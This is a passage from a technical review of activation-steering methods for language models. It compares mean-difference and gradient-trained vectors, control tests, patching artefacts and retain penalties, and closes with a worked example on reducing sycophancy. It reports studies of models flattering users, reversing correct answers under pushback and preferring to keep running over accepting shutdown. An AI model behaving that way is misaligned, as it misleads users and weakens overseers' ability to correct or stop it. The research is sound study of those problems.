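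They then kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, a vector that changes the judgement should raise A relative to B. One that encodes the letters should still raise C relative to A. The researchers tested all five alternative assignments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in log-odds for three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected), after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

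| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

After every reassignment of the letters, the answers shifted much more towards the old letters than towards the intended meaning, and in two cases they moved away from that meaning. With only the original letters, the direction looks like a complete success, because a shift of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100. The largest shift towards the intended meaning after a reassignment, 2.18, came when A still stood for taboo, so lowering the score of A counted towards both shifts.

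A larger test also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. In all four models, the shift depended more on the letter than on its row. The shift carried over weakly to the matching symbols, so a vector that raised C also raised Z and, slightly, 3. In Mistral-7B, the effect was 4.68 with the original letters, 0.97 with X, Y, Z and 0.32 with 1, 2, 3. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception because its answers shifted more towards the option's meaning than towards its letter.

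The unsteered models classified only 47% to 51% of the situations correctly on average, where guessing would give 33%, so the new letters might have confused them. But the old letters still gained more than the meaning did when the researchers kept only the pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six assignments.

The researchers built the vector from differences between situations, using activations recorded just before the model answers. By then the model has read the options and is about to write C after one prompt and A after the other, so the activations differ in the planned letter as well as in the judgement. When the researchers instead recorded activations at the end of the situation's description, before the question and the options, the vector's effect on the old letters fell by 98.3%. Its effect on the meaning was also close to zero, so removing the letter's influence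 did not make the vector useful.

Gao and colleagues then used their gradient-based method to split the mean difference into a part that changes the choice of letter and a remainder. The next table gives the shift in probability towards the old letter, averaged over the five reassignments.

| Vector | Share of the squared length | Shift towards the old letter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 100% | 0.215 |
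| Its letter part | 15.4% | 0.207 |
| Its remainder | 84.6% | 0.002 |
| Letter part, scaled to full length | – | 0.390 |
| Remainder, scaled to full length | – | 0.003 |
| Local gradient direction, same length | – | 0.417 |

The letter part makes up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produces 96.3% of its effect. The remainder had little effect on the meaning either, so removing the letter part doesn't leave a good vector for judgement.

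At equal length, the local gradient direction shifted answers towards the old letter about twice as strongly as the mean difference did (0.417 against 0.215). This is expected, because the researchers computed the gradient from the old letters' scores. The part of the mean difference that affects the letters did almost as well when scaled to the same length, which suggests that the gradient did better mostly because it has no part that leaves the answers unchanged.

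A gradient picks up anything that changes the score, including the answer format when the score is the logit of a letter. In ChainSearch, training on correct answers did not produce more correct answers. On NormBank, the answers do change, but only relabeling the options reveals why.

Better data can reduce the problem. Gao and colleagues built a mean difference under each of the six assignments, averaged the six, and rescaled the result to the original length. In all four models, the effect on the old letters fell relative to the effect on the meaning, and in Llama and Gemma the effect on the meaning became the larger of the two. The shift under the original letters dropped from 4.62 to 1.26, but when the models wrote out the label itself, the shift rose from 2.85 to 3.91. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly averages its letter-based differences over both orders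 of A and B.

The same averaging should work for gradients, although Gao and colleagues didn't try it. Across the six assignments, the target is "C over A" as often as it is "A over C", so any part of the gradient that depends only on the letters cancels. The average leaves the part that depends on what the letters mean in each prompt, which is the part the user wants. That part may be small in late layers, where the answer letter is already determined.

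On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, in which the model judges actions as bad, ok or good, the mean difference moved answers more towards the intended meaning (by 0.07 to 0.20 in probability) than towards the old letter (−0.02 to 0.10) under all five reassignments. The cause is unclear. The researchers steered three of the four models at an earlier layer than before, and on NormBank the letter effect was also weaker at earlier layers. The pairs also described unrelated actions, so the vectors may have included more of the content. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, answers moved more towards the old letter overall, with Qwen again the exception.

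A vector can also move answers towards the right label without improving the judgement. Adding the NormBank vector to both the chef's prompt and the engineer's made both look more acceptable, but didn't help the models tell which was more acceptable. With the original letters, it reduced their accuracy on this comparison by 1.48 percentage points relative to random vectors.

Multiple-choice scores also predicted written answers poorly. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors on two Llama-2 chat models and had three language models rate the free-form answers from 0 to 10. These ratings closely matched those of human annotators. The refusal vector greatly raised the score of the refusing option but did not increase refusal in the written answers (a change of −0.13). The sycophancy vector didn't raise the multiple-choice score, but it raised the sycophancy rating of the written answers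 by 1.11 points.

### A vector that adds a label

When a model's mistakes all have the same correct answer, a mean difference can capture that answer instead of the skill. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied such a case in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct always answered "entailment" when asked whether one statement follows from another. This is correct for "Alice is a friend of Bob" and "Bob is a friend of Alice", but not for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice", whose correct label is "contradiction".

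The researchers subtracted the average activation on questions the model got wrong from the average on questions it got right. A model that always answers "entailment" is right exactly when that is the correct label, so the two groups of questions differ in their label as much as in the model's success. The resulting direction may therefore represent the label rather than correct reasoning.

Adding the vector only on contradiction questions raised accuracy on them from 0% to 100%. When the researchers then added it on questions that the model already answered well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500 questions.

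Two further tests support the view that the vector only promotes a word. Adding a constant to the label's logit gave the same accuracy as the vector on the original questions and on three other reasoning benchmarks. Adding the vector only at the final label produced its full effect, while adding it only during the model's step-by-step reasoning had no effect.

Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the other answers, but their results list perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used for the audit. If those figures are right, a weaker vector might have passed the audit. That vector could still be a bias towards one word, because a constant bias can separate the two groups of questions if the model leans less strongly towards "entailment" on one of them. The vector's sign is also puzzling.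 Subtracting questions whose correct label is "contradiction" from questions whose correct label is "entailment" should give a vector that points towards "entailment", yet adding it produced "contradiction".

Yuan and Vlachos didn't test a vector based on output gradients, but one could fail in the same way. If it is trained only to produce "contradiction" on the failed questions, it can lower the loss by making that word more likely on every question. But its training data can also include questions whose correct answer is "entailment", so that the loss penalises a vector that changes those answers. For the mean difference, the obvious remedy is to balance successes and failures within each label, which is impossible when the model has never answered "contradiction" correctly.

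### Controls that disturb the model equally

Relabelling the options tests one explanation at a time. A broader test is to check how many other directions raise the score as much as the steering vector does. SteerCheck does this with control directions that disturb the model's output on unrelated text equally, as measured by KL divergence.

Luo and colleagues justify this choice with the approximation behind the retain penalty. If the divergence on neutral prompts is $\kappa$, a small step along $v$ changes the target score by about

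$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{g\cdot v}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score and $F$ the Fisher information matrix on the neutral prompts. Suppose two vectors of equal length have $g\cdot v$ equal to 2 and 1, and $v^\top F v$ equal to 16 and 1. At equal length, the first vector looks twice as effective. At equal KL divergence, it is only half as effective, because it disturbs the neutral prompts much more. The vector with the largest ratio is $F^{-1}g$, the same direction that a retain penalty favours.

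The researchers tested a mean difference meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B on 128 items. It raised the logit of the preferred answer relative to its alternative by 4.23. They compared it with three sets of 320 controls: random directions, random combinations of the eight directions along which activations vary most, and mean differences rebuilt after randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference. The random reversals should remove the behaviour while keeping everything else about the method.

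| Controls | Effect exceeded by 5% of the controls | Controls stronger than the vector | Controls with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The random directions had 26.5% of the vector's effect on average. To first order, their effects should average to zero, since each direction is as likely as its opposite. Disturbing the model at this strength must therefore favour the preferred answer by itself, presumably through nonlinear effects.

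Control directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. At a similarity of 0.3, only 9% of a control's squared length lies along the vector. Outperforming random directions is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the one direction for a behaviour.

The vector narrowly failed the comparison with the random-sign controls, because the researchers had set a strict significance threshold of 0.01 and the adjusted p-value was 0.016. But the four controls that beat it all had cosine similarities above 0.80 with it, so they were close copies and not unrelated directions that happened to work. If most pair differences lie along one line, any sum of them with random signs also lies mostly along that line, and matching the KL divergence restores its strength. The spread of these cosine similarities is roughly

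$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i\cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the mean difference scaled to length one. For this vector $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce it. The same geometry may explain an odd result in Yuan and Vlachos's paper, where a vector built from shuffled labels also turned every answer into "contradiction".

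Even a vector that beats every control may change a different behaviour from the one intended. A model that flatters users less should correct them when they are wrong and agree when they are right. Luo and colleagues tested this on 64 facts, each with one prompt where the user states a wrong answer and one where the user states the correct answer. They used two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and two ways of scoring the answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, so the vector seemed to make the model oppose the user rather than favour the correct answer.

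The written answers again did not match the scores. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had failed with both scoring methods, but according to three human raters, steering made it state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong and no less often to users who were right. Qwen3-14B had passed with one scoring method, but its written answers improved by only 2 points, which could be chance.

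Some vectors do pass SteerCheck. A vector for switching from English to French beat all three kinds of control in both models, and a vector for less toxic text did so in one of them. The audit covers only mean differences, and its measurements of effect against cosine similarity come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

A vector's specificity also depends on the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors for carrying out a task against control vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 and no control exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, while three structured controls reached 0.61 to 0.67.

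### When part of an activation has more effect than the whole

Training is also a concern because an optimiser that searches for a large effect may find one that the model would never produce on its own. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured this for activation patching. To patch an activation, a researcher runs a model on one input, replaces all or part of the activation with its value from a second input, and measures how far the output moves towards the second input's output. For example, if the inputs are a positive and a negative film review, the patch might move the prediction from "great" to "terrible".

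One would expect the whole activation to have at least as much effect as any part of it. But parts that researchers find by training often have more, and researchers have read this as a sign that they isolated the concept especially well. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that there is a simpler explanation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $g$ the gradient of the output score. To first order, replacing the whole activation changes the score by $g\cdot\Delta$. Replacing only the part along a direction $d$ of length one adds $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$ to the activation, which changes the score by

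$$(g\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Take $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $g=(1,1)$. The inputs differ only in the first number, but the output depends on both.

| What the patch replaces | Change to the activation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the change $\Delta$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the gradient $g$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| The part along the direction halfway between them | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |

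The halfway direction has a larger effect because it raises the second number by 0.35. That number is the same for both inputs, so patching the whole activation would not change it. The extra effect is a real change in the output, but the model doesn't produce it when given the second input.

The same holds over many pairs of inputs if their gradients all point the same way. Patching along the mean change or along the gradient then has the same effect as patching everything, and every direction between the two has more. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the direction halfway between has the largest effect, which is

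$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times that of the whole activation. Just before the output, the median angle in tasks with two possible answers was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a factor of 3.3.

The experiments covered 90 tasks and fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained each direction with distributed alignment search, a standard method that uses gradient descent to find the part of an activation to patch. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger effects, the typical direction just before the output had 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of the whole activation, depending on the model. The researchers then changed only the loss, to penalise any distance from the effect of the whole activation. From the same starting points, training now ended a median of 3.0% from that effect, which showed that the objective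 had caused most of the excess.

At earlier layers, the theory is less exact but the pattern is similar. Across thousands of locations in six small models, patching along the mean difference had 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole activation. The ratio was 0.93 for the average gradient and 2.11 for the direction halfway between the two. Changing the loss again removed most of the excess, as long as the new loss's target was the effect of patching the whole activation at that location. At 4,300 locations, a direction trained with cross-entropy changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small.

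The study is about patching, so its numbers don't apply to steering with added vectors. The size of a patch depends on how much the two inputs differ along $d$. Steering adds the same vector $v$ to every input, so its first-order effect is $g\cdot v$, and the halfway direction has no advantage over the gradient.

Cross-entropy rewards a steering vector for making its target text ever more likely, beyond what any ordinary prompt would achieve, unlike a loss that stops at a chosen level, such as the one Meek and colleagues used against cheating. A trained vector's success shows that the model can be pushed into a behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour this way.

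### Whether different vectors use the same circuits

If trained vectors worked by a different mechanism from mean differences, they should act on different parts of the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested this for vectors that control refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?* They compared a mean difference with two trained vectors, one optimised by cross-entropy and the other on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Within each model, Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 3B, all three vectors act at the same layer.

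For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that carries most of the steering effect:

1. Run the model with and without the vector on the same text, and find the tokens where the two predictions differ.
2. For every connection after the steered layer, multiply the change in the signal it carries by the gradient of the logit difference between the two predictions. Average the gradient over ten steering strengths, from weak to full.
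3. Add connections to the circuit, starting with those that contribute most.
4. Steer the model again, but hold all connections outside the circuit at their unsteered values. Stop when the circuit recovers at least 85% of the steering effect on the logits.

For the mean difference, about a tenth of the connections was enough (900 of 8,790 in Gemma). The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10%.

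Yet the vectors were not very similar. Their cosine similarities were between 0.10 and 0.42, so any two shared only 1% to 18% of their squared length. Cheng and colleagues looked for the common part by setting the less important entries of each vector to zero. They could remove about 85% of the entries in Gemma and 96% in Llama with little loss of effect, and the remaining entries overlapped more than expected by chance. This fits the earlier argument that many different vectors can have the same effect on a target.

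Cheng and colleagues also tested how steering acts on attention. An attention head computes scores that determine which tokens it reads from, then copies information from those tokens. When the researchers held all scores at their unsteered values, the mean difference lost only 8.83% of its effect on average, compared with 64% when they froze the copied information. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, freezing the attention weights inside the network removed 58% of the total excess from trained patches. This is another reason not to treat patches and added vectors alike. However, Cheng and colleagues froze the scores only for the mean difference, and a trained vector might depend more on them.

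The overlap between circuits is good evidence that the three methods control refusal through much the same parts of these two models. But the study covers one behaviour at one layer, which the researchers chose because it suited the mean difference. It traces circuits only in examples of successful refusal steering, at the tokens where steering changed the prediction. The large parts of the vectors that differ could still have different side effects on unrelated prompts.

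## Controlling behaviour with fewer side effects

Many vectors can produce the same behaviour, so a user has some freedom to choose one with fewer side effects. The choice depends on the training examples, the protected properties, the vector's strength and position, and the tests it has to pass. Most of this applies to both mean-difference and gradient-derived vectors.

### Training on the behaviour itself

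A steering vector captures whatever separates the wanted examples from the unwanted ones. If the wanted answer is always the letter C, the vector may mainly promote C, as Gao and colleagues found. One remedy is to vary everything the user doesn't care about, such as the letters, the order of the options and the wording of the question. Full written responses are better still, because a vector can work on multiple-choice questions and leave free text unchanged.

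Good pairs of full responses are harder to make. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, first had a second language model edit a response into one version with the behaviour and one without it, but this worked poorly for behaviours such as sycophancy and corrigibility. They then gave the model being steered each question twice, once with an instruction to show the behaviour and once with an instruction to show its opposite. For the vectors based on responses, they removed the instructions before recording activations, which keeps their wording out of the vector. Both responses also come from the same model so, unlike in AxBench, the difference in activations doesn't include a difference between two models' writing styles.

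The pairs should also be balanced for known confounds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If most of the examples of old people are men, a vector for age will also change gender. The paper therefore uses a language model to generate balanced pairs that differ only in the target trait. A vector trained by gradient descent on unbalanced examples could have the same flaw, since changing gender would also lower the loss.

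The covariance filter from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* can help when the confounds are unknown. In a test on 20 concepts, examples of only 5 to 10 unrelated concepts gave most of the benefit.

Better training data can't make every behaviour easy to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested seven kinds of training prompt and found that behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard to steer with the others.

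### What a retain penalty leaves unprotected

A retain penalty protects only what its prompts cover, and it can make other side effects worse. Suppose the target score has gradient $g=(1,1)$, so that two numbers in the activation raise it equally. Changing the first number also alters the answers to the retain prompts, while changing the second mostly alters answers to prompts that nobody included. In the earlier approximation, the best vector points along

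$$F^{-1}g=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the penalty, the shortest vector that raises the score by 1 is $(0.5, 0.5)$. With the penalty, it is about $(0.09, 0.91)$. The first component, which affects the retain prompts, shrinks by about 80%, and the second grows by about the same amount.

The retain prompts should therefore include the behaviours closest to the target, unusual versions of them, and a broad sample of ordinary use. In Goyal and Daumé's refusal experiment, examples of justified refusals protected the model's response to ordinary harmful requests but not to adversarial ones. Adding adversarial prompts is an obvious next step, though Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new attacks. It also helps to leave a few important properties out of training and use them only for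 testing. If steering damages them, the retain prompts are probably too narrow.

A penalty can also suppress the intended effect. *The Halt Vector* (2026), a paper on training a steering effect into a reasoning model, penalised movement in every direction except the intended one. None of the penalty weights brought the unwanted movement within the limit the researchers had set in advance. At a weight of 16, the activations moved only 0.5% as far in the intended direction as they did without the penalty. If the intended effect and the side effects shrink together as the weight rises, the penalty does little more than lowering the steering strength would.

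### Training the strength and steering only the prompt

Bao and colleagues train the strength $\alpha$ and the vector $v$ together instead of searching for a strength afterwards. This is delicate because the activation changes by the product $\alpha v$. With the Adam optimiser, one training step changes $\alpha$ by about its learning rate $\eta_\alpha$ and each entry of $v$ by about $\eta_v$, so part of the change in each entry of $\alpha v$ has size

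$$\eta_\alpha\,\eta_v.$$

If this product grew with the model's width $n$, training would become unstable in large models, and if it shrank, training would stall. Bao and colleagues therefore scale the starting value and learning rate of $\alpha$ with $\sqrt n$, and those of the entries of $v$ with $1/\sqrt n$. For a width of 4,096, these factors are 64 and 1/64. The remaining settings still require a search, but only once per layer instead of once per vector.

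Joint training with the cross-entropy loss raised the AxBench score from 0.663 to 0.736 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.788 to 0.821 on Gemma-2-9B. Joint training made little difference with a preference loss, and on Gemma-2-9B the score fell from 0.892 to 0.886.

Side effects depended much more on which tokens the vector was added to. Users normally add a vector to every token, including those the model writes. Bao and colleagues also trained vectors to add only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Such a vector still influences the response, because attention carries information from the altered tokens to later ones. The table gives results for vectors trained jointly with a preference loss.

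| Model | Steering method | AxBench score | General knowledge | Arithmetic | Steering score on arithmetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | – | 74% | 93% | – |
| | Written prompt | 1.075 | 62% | 89% | 1.33 |
| | Vector on every token | 0.886 | 41% | 4% | 0.75 |
| | Vector on four prompt tokens | 0.905 | 56% | 67% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | – | 74% | 97% | – |
| | Written prompt | 1.060 | 64% | 93% | 1.47 |
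| | Vector on every token | 0.982 | 39% | 7% | 0.90 |
| | Vector on four prompt tokens | 1.102 | 59% | 79% | 1.08 |

The prompt-only vectors steered slightly better on AxBench and preserved far more arithmetic accuracy, although Qwen still lost 18 percentage points. The last column applies the AxBench scoring rule to arithmetic prompts, which averaged about 1,000 tokens. On these long prompts, the four altered tokens had less influence in Gemma but were still enough to steer Qwen.

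Adding the vector to every token has the advantage of keeping the concept in the answer more reliably when a user tries to suppress it through the prompt. Reducing a vector added this way to 80% or 50% strength gave a worse balance between this robustness and the model's abilities than the prompt-only vector did.

Bao and colleagues report that a vector made to be applied at every token, including a mean difference, can't simply be applied to the prompt instead, because the best directions for the two positions differ.

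### The smallest step that works

General damage grows faster than the intended effect as the step gets larger, so it is better to use the smallest step that achieves the goal. That step differs between prompts, and Davaripour (2026) chose it separately for each one in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*.

The model answered two-option questions about whether a process should shut down or keep running. The steering vector was a local gradient direction for this choice, averaged over both orders of the options. The procedure has four steps:

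1. Use a classifier to check whether the prompt is about a shutdown. If it isn't, leave the model alone.
2. If the model already prefers to accept the shutdown, leave it alone.
3. Otherwise, try five strengths, from 1% to 20% of the activation's length, starting with the smallest. Keep the first one that switches the answer without moving much probability away from the two valid options.
4. If none of them works, return the original answer.

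On new scenarios, this procedure switched only 2 of the 84 answers it targeted (2.4%). It changed none of 192 answers to unrelated questions, but that is weak evidence of precision because the classifier had wrongly flagged only 16 of those questions. At a 2.4% switching rate, we would expect fewer than one of those 16 answers to change.

All the successes, including two on validation data, were on questions where the model already accepted the shutdown when the options were swapped. The vector may have resolved an inconsistency without changing a firm preference. Davaripour also points out that a fair baseline would need the same number of attempts, and the experiment includes neither random directions nor a mean difference. The procedure also requires a label for which option means "stop". For free text, a classifier or judge would have to supply that label.

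### The largest change within fixed limits

Sometimes the user wants as much change as the model can tolerate. Raj sets the tolerance first and then looks for the largest behaviour change within it. The experiments use mean differences for seven behaviours, steered in both directions, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

1. Build a vector at every layer and choose the layer with the largest effect on validation questions.
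2. Test four strengths in each direction. Keep those for which the lower confidence limit on all three protected benchmarks stays within the allowed loss.
3. Choose the strength with the largest behaviour change, or leave the model unsteered if no strength qualifies.
4. Fix the layer and strength, then repeat every measurement on new questions. A failure here doesn't permit another choice.

The protocol selected 109 different settings. Their mean gain was 0.125 on validation questions and 0.124 on new ones, which means that the probability of the target answer rose by about 12 percentage points. The capability limits held up less well:

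| Allowed loss | Settings that steer, out of 56 | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Whether a vector meets the strictest limit depends partly on the size of the test. Suppose steering changes 5% of 1,500 answers, correcting as many as it makes wrong. The confidence interval for the change in accuracy then extends to 1.1 points below zero, so the vector fails the 1-point limit even though accuracy did not fall.

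Raj compared the vectors with three kinds of control: random directions of equal length, mean differences with randomly swapped labels, and random directions that caused equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The controls' mean gains were about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003, respectively. Some individual controls were strong, however, and in 30 of the 109 settings the real vector failed to exceed the 97.5th percentile of its 20 swapped-label controls. This fits the SteerCheck result that swapped-label controls often lie close to the original vector or its opposite, so their effects can be large but average to zero.

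The limits also don't prevent side effects they don't measure. Under the 3-point limit, accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, although with 64 problems per test the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. In free-form answers rated from 0 to 4, steering changed sycophancy as intended, from 2.29 down to 1.35 or up to 2.77, but hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered.

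New questions in the same format are an easy test of a steering vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also tested steered models on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. When Gemma-2-2B was steered with a mean difference, its responses expressed the concept as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance to the user's instruction grew from 0.27 to 0.61 on a 2-point scale. With a RePS vector, the loss grew from 0.48 to 0.82.

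Raj tested only mean differences, but the protocol works for any vector with an adjustable strength. Running it on an optimised vector with the same limits would compare the two kinds of vector directly.

### A worked example: less flattery

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to stop endorsing users' mistakes and overpraising their work while staying accurate and warm. The developer first has to define the target, which here includes only sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and harmful reversals. Earlier research reviewed in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found separate directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) separates harmful reversals, in which the model gives up a correct answer after the user objects, from desirable ones, in which it corrects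 an error.

A vaguer contrast can change behaviour it was not meant to change. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) made a steering vector by subtracting Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average activations before agreement from those before disagreement. He then tested both sides of each topic, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. Adding the vector reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The usual test presents only false or debatable claims, so it would not have revealed this second effect.

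The developer can build the protected properties into the data:

| Property | Training examples | Test on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting mistakes | The user states something false. Prefer a friendly correction to agreement. | Free-form answers, including evasive ones |
| Agreeing with the truth | The user states the true version. Prefer agreement to a false correction. | About 500 true statements |
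| Honest feedback | Weak and strong drafts. Prefer accurate feedback to excessive praise or criticism. | Drafts of known quality |
| Accepting valid corrections | Retain prompts in which the user points out a real error. | New errors by the model |
| Warmth | Equally friendly responses in every pair, and retain prompts that ask for comfort. | Human ratings of tone |
| Everything else | Retain prompts with ordinary questions and harmful requests. | Arithmetic, adversarial prompts, other languages |

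Because both responses in a pair are equally friendly, a colder tone doesn't help distinguish them. Because each claim has a true and a false version, a general tendency to agree or disagree doesn't help either. The developer can train a vector on these pairs with a preference loss and a retain penalty, build a mean difference from the same pairs, and write a system prompt with the same aim. The same limits then apply to all three methods.

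Suppose we accept at most a 2-point drop in agreement with true statements. At full strength, the trained vector cuts agreement with false claims from 60% to 20%, but agreement with true ones falls from 95% to 85%. At half strength, they fall to 35% and 94%. Only half strength stays within the limit, provided the test is large enough to measure such a small drop. If steering switches 5% of the answers, a 2-point margin of error requires about 480 true statements.

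Smaller tests can miss side effects. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found that Qwen 3 32B still got 16 of 16 facts right when they used a mean difference to steer it against sycophancy. But a model with a true error rate of 17% would get a perfect score on 16 questions about one time in twenty. Their other precautions are worth copying. They chose the strength on a separate set of questions and showed every question in both answer orders, because Gemma 2 27B favoured option A 93% of the time. They also tested random vectors, which reduced Qwen's sycophancy on average. The mean difference reduced it more, but by less than two standard deviations.

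The final test should check for evasive answers, because steering may remove only the most obvious flattery. In *Beacon* (2025), steering reduced openly emotional agreement, but a larger share of the remaining failures were answers that hedged to avoid conflict. The developer should also be ready to drop steering, since *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* found no usable direction for giving in to pushback in either of its models.

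### When a mean difference is the better choice

For detection, a mean difference performs as well as a trained probe on AxBench and takes one subtraction to compute. It also suits cases where nobody can write the target text, for example when a developer has transcripts of a model behaving well and badly but doesn't know what the model should have written at each point.

Some users can't run backward passes, or can't afford them on long transcripts. They save on the choice of layer too, because an optimised vector requires a new training run for every layer tried. Hundia and colleagues choose the layer for a mean difference from the activations they have already recorded. They project each activation onto the vector and compute

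$$d'=\frac{|m_+-m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(s_+^2+s_-^2)}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average projections of the positive and negative examples and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. A high $d'$ means that the layer separates the two groups well. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 97% of the best improvement, with 15 test runs instead of 110. On free-form answers, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations.

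Mean differences also need little data. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, they kept a larger share of their full effect than ReFT-r1 did when only a few examples were used, though their full effect was smaller than ReFT-r1's.

The last case is a target score that is easy to game, such as the logit of a letter. A mean difference doesn't use the score, so it can't exploit the score's flaws. It can still pick up the same flaw from its examples, as it did on NormBank.

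An optimised vector is worth training when the developer can write complete target responses, list the properties to protect, and test the result on something that training didn't use. Even then, it makes sense to build the mean-difference vector first, because no training is needed if that vector reaches the target within the limits.
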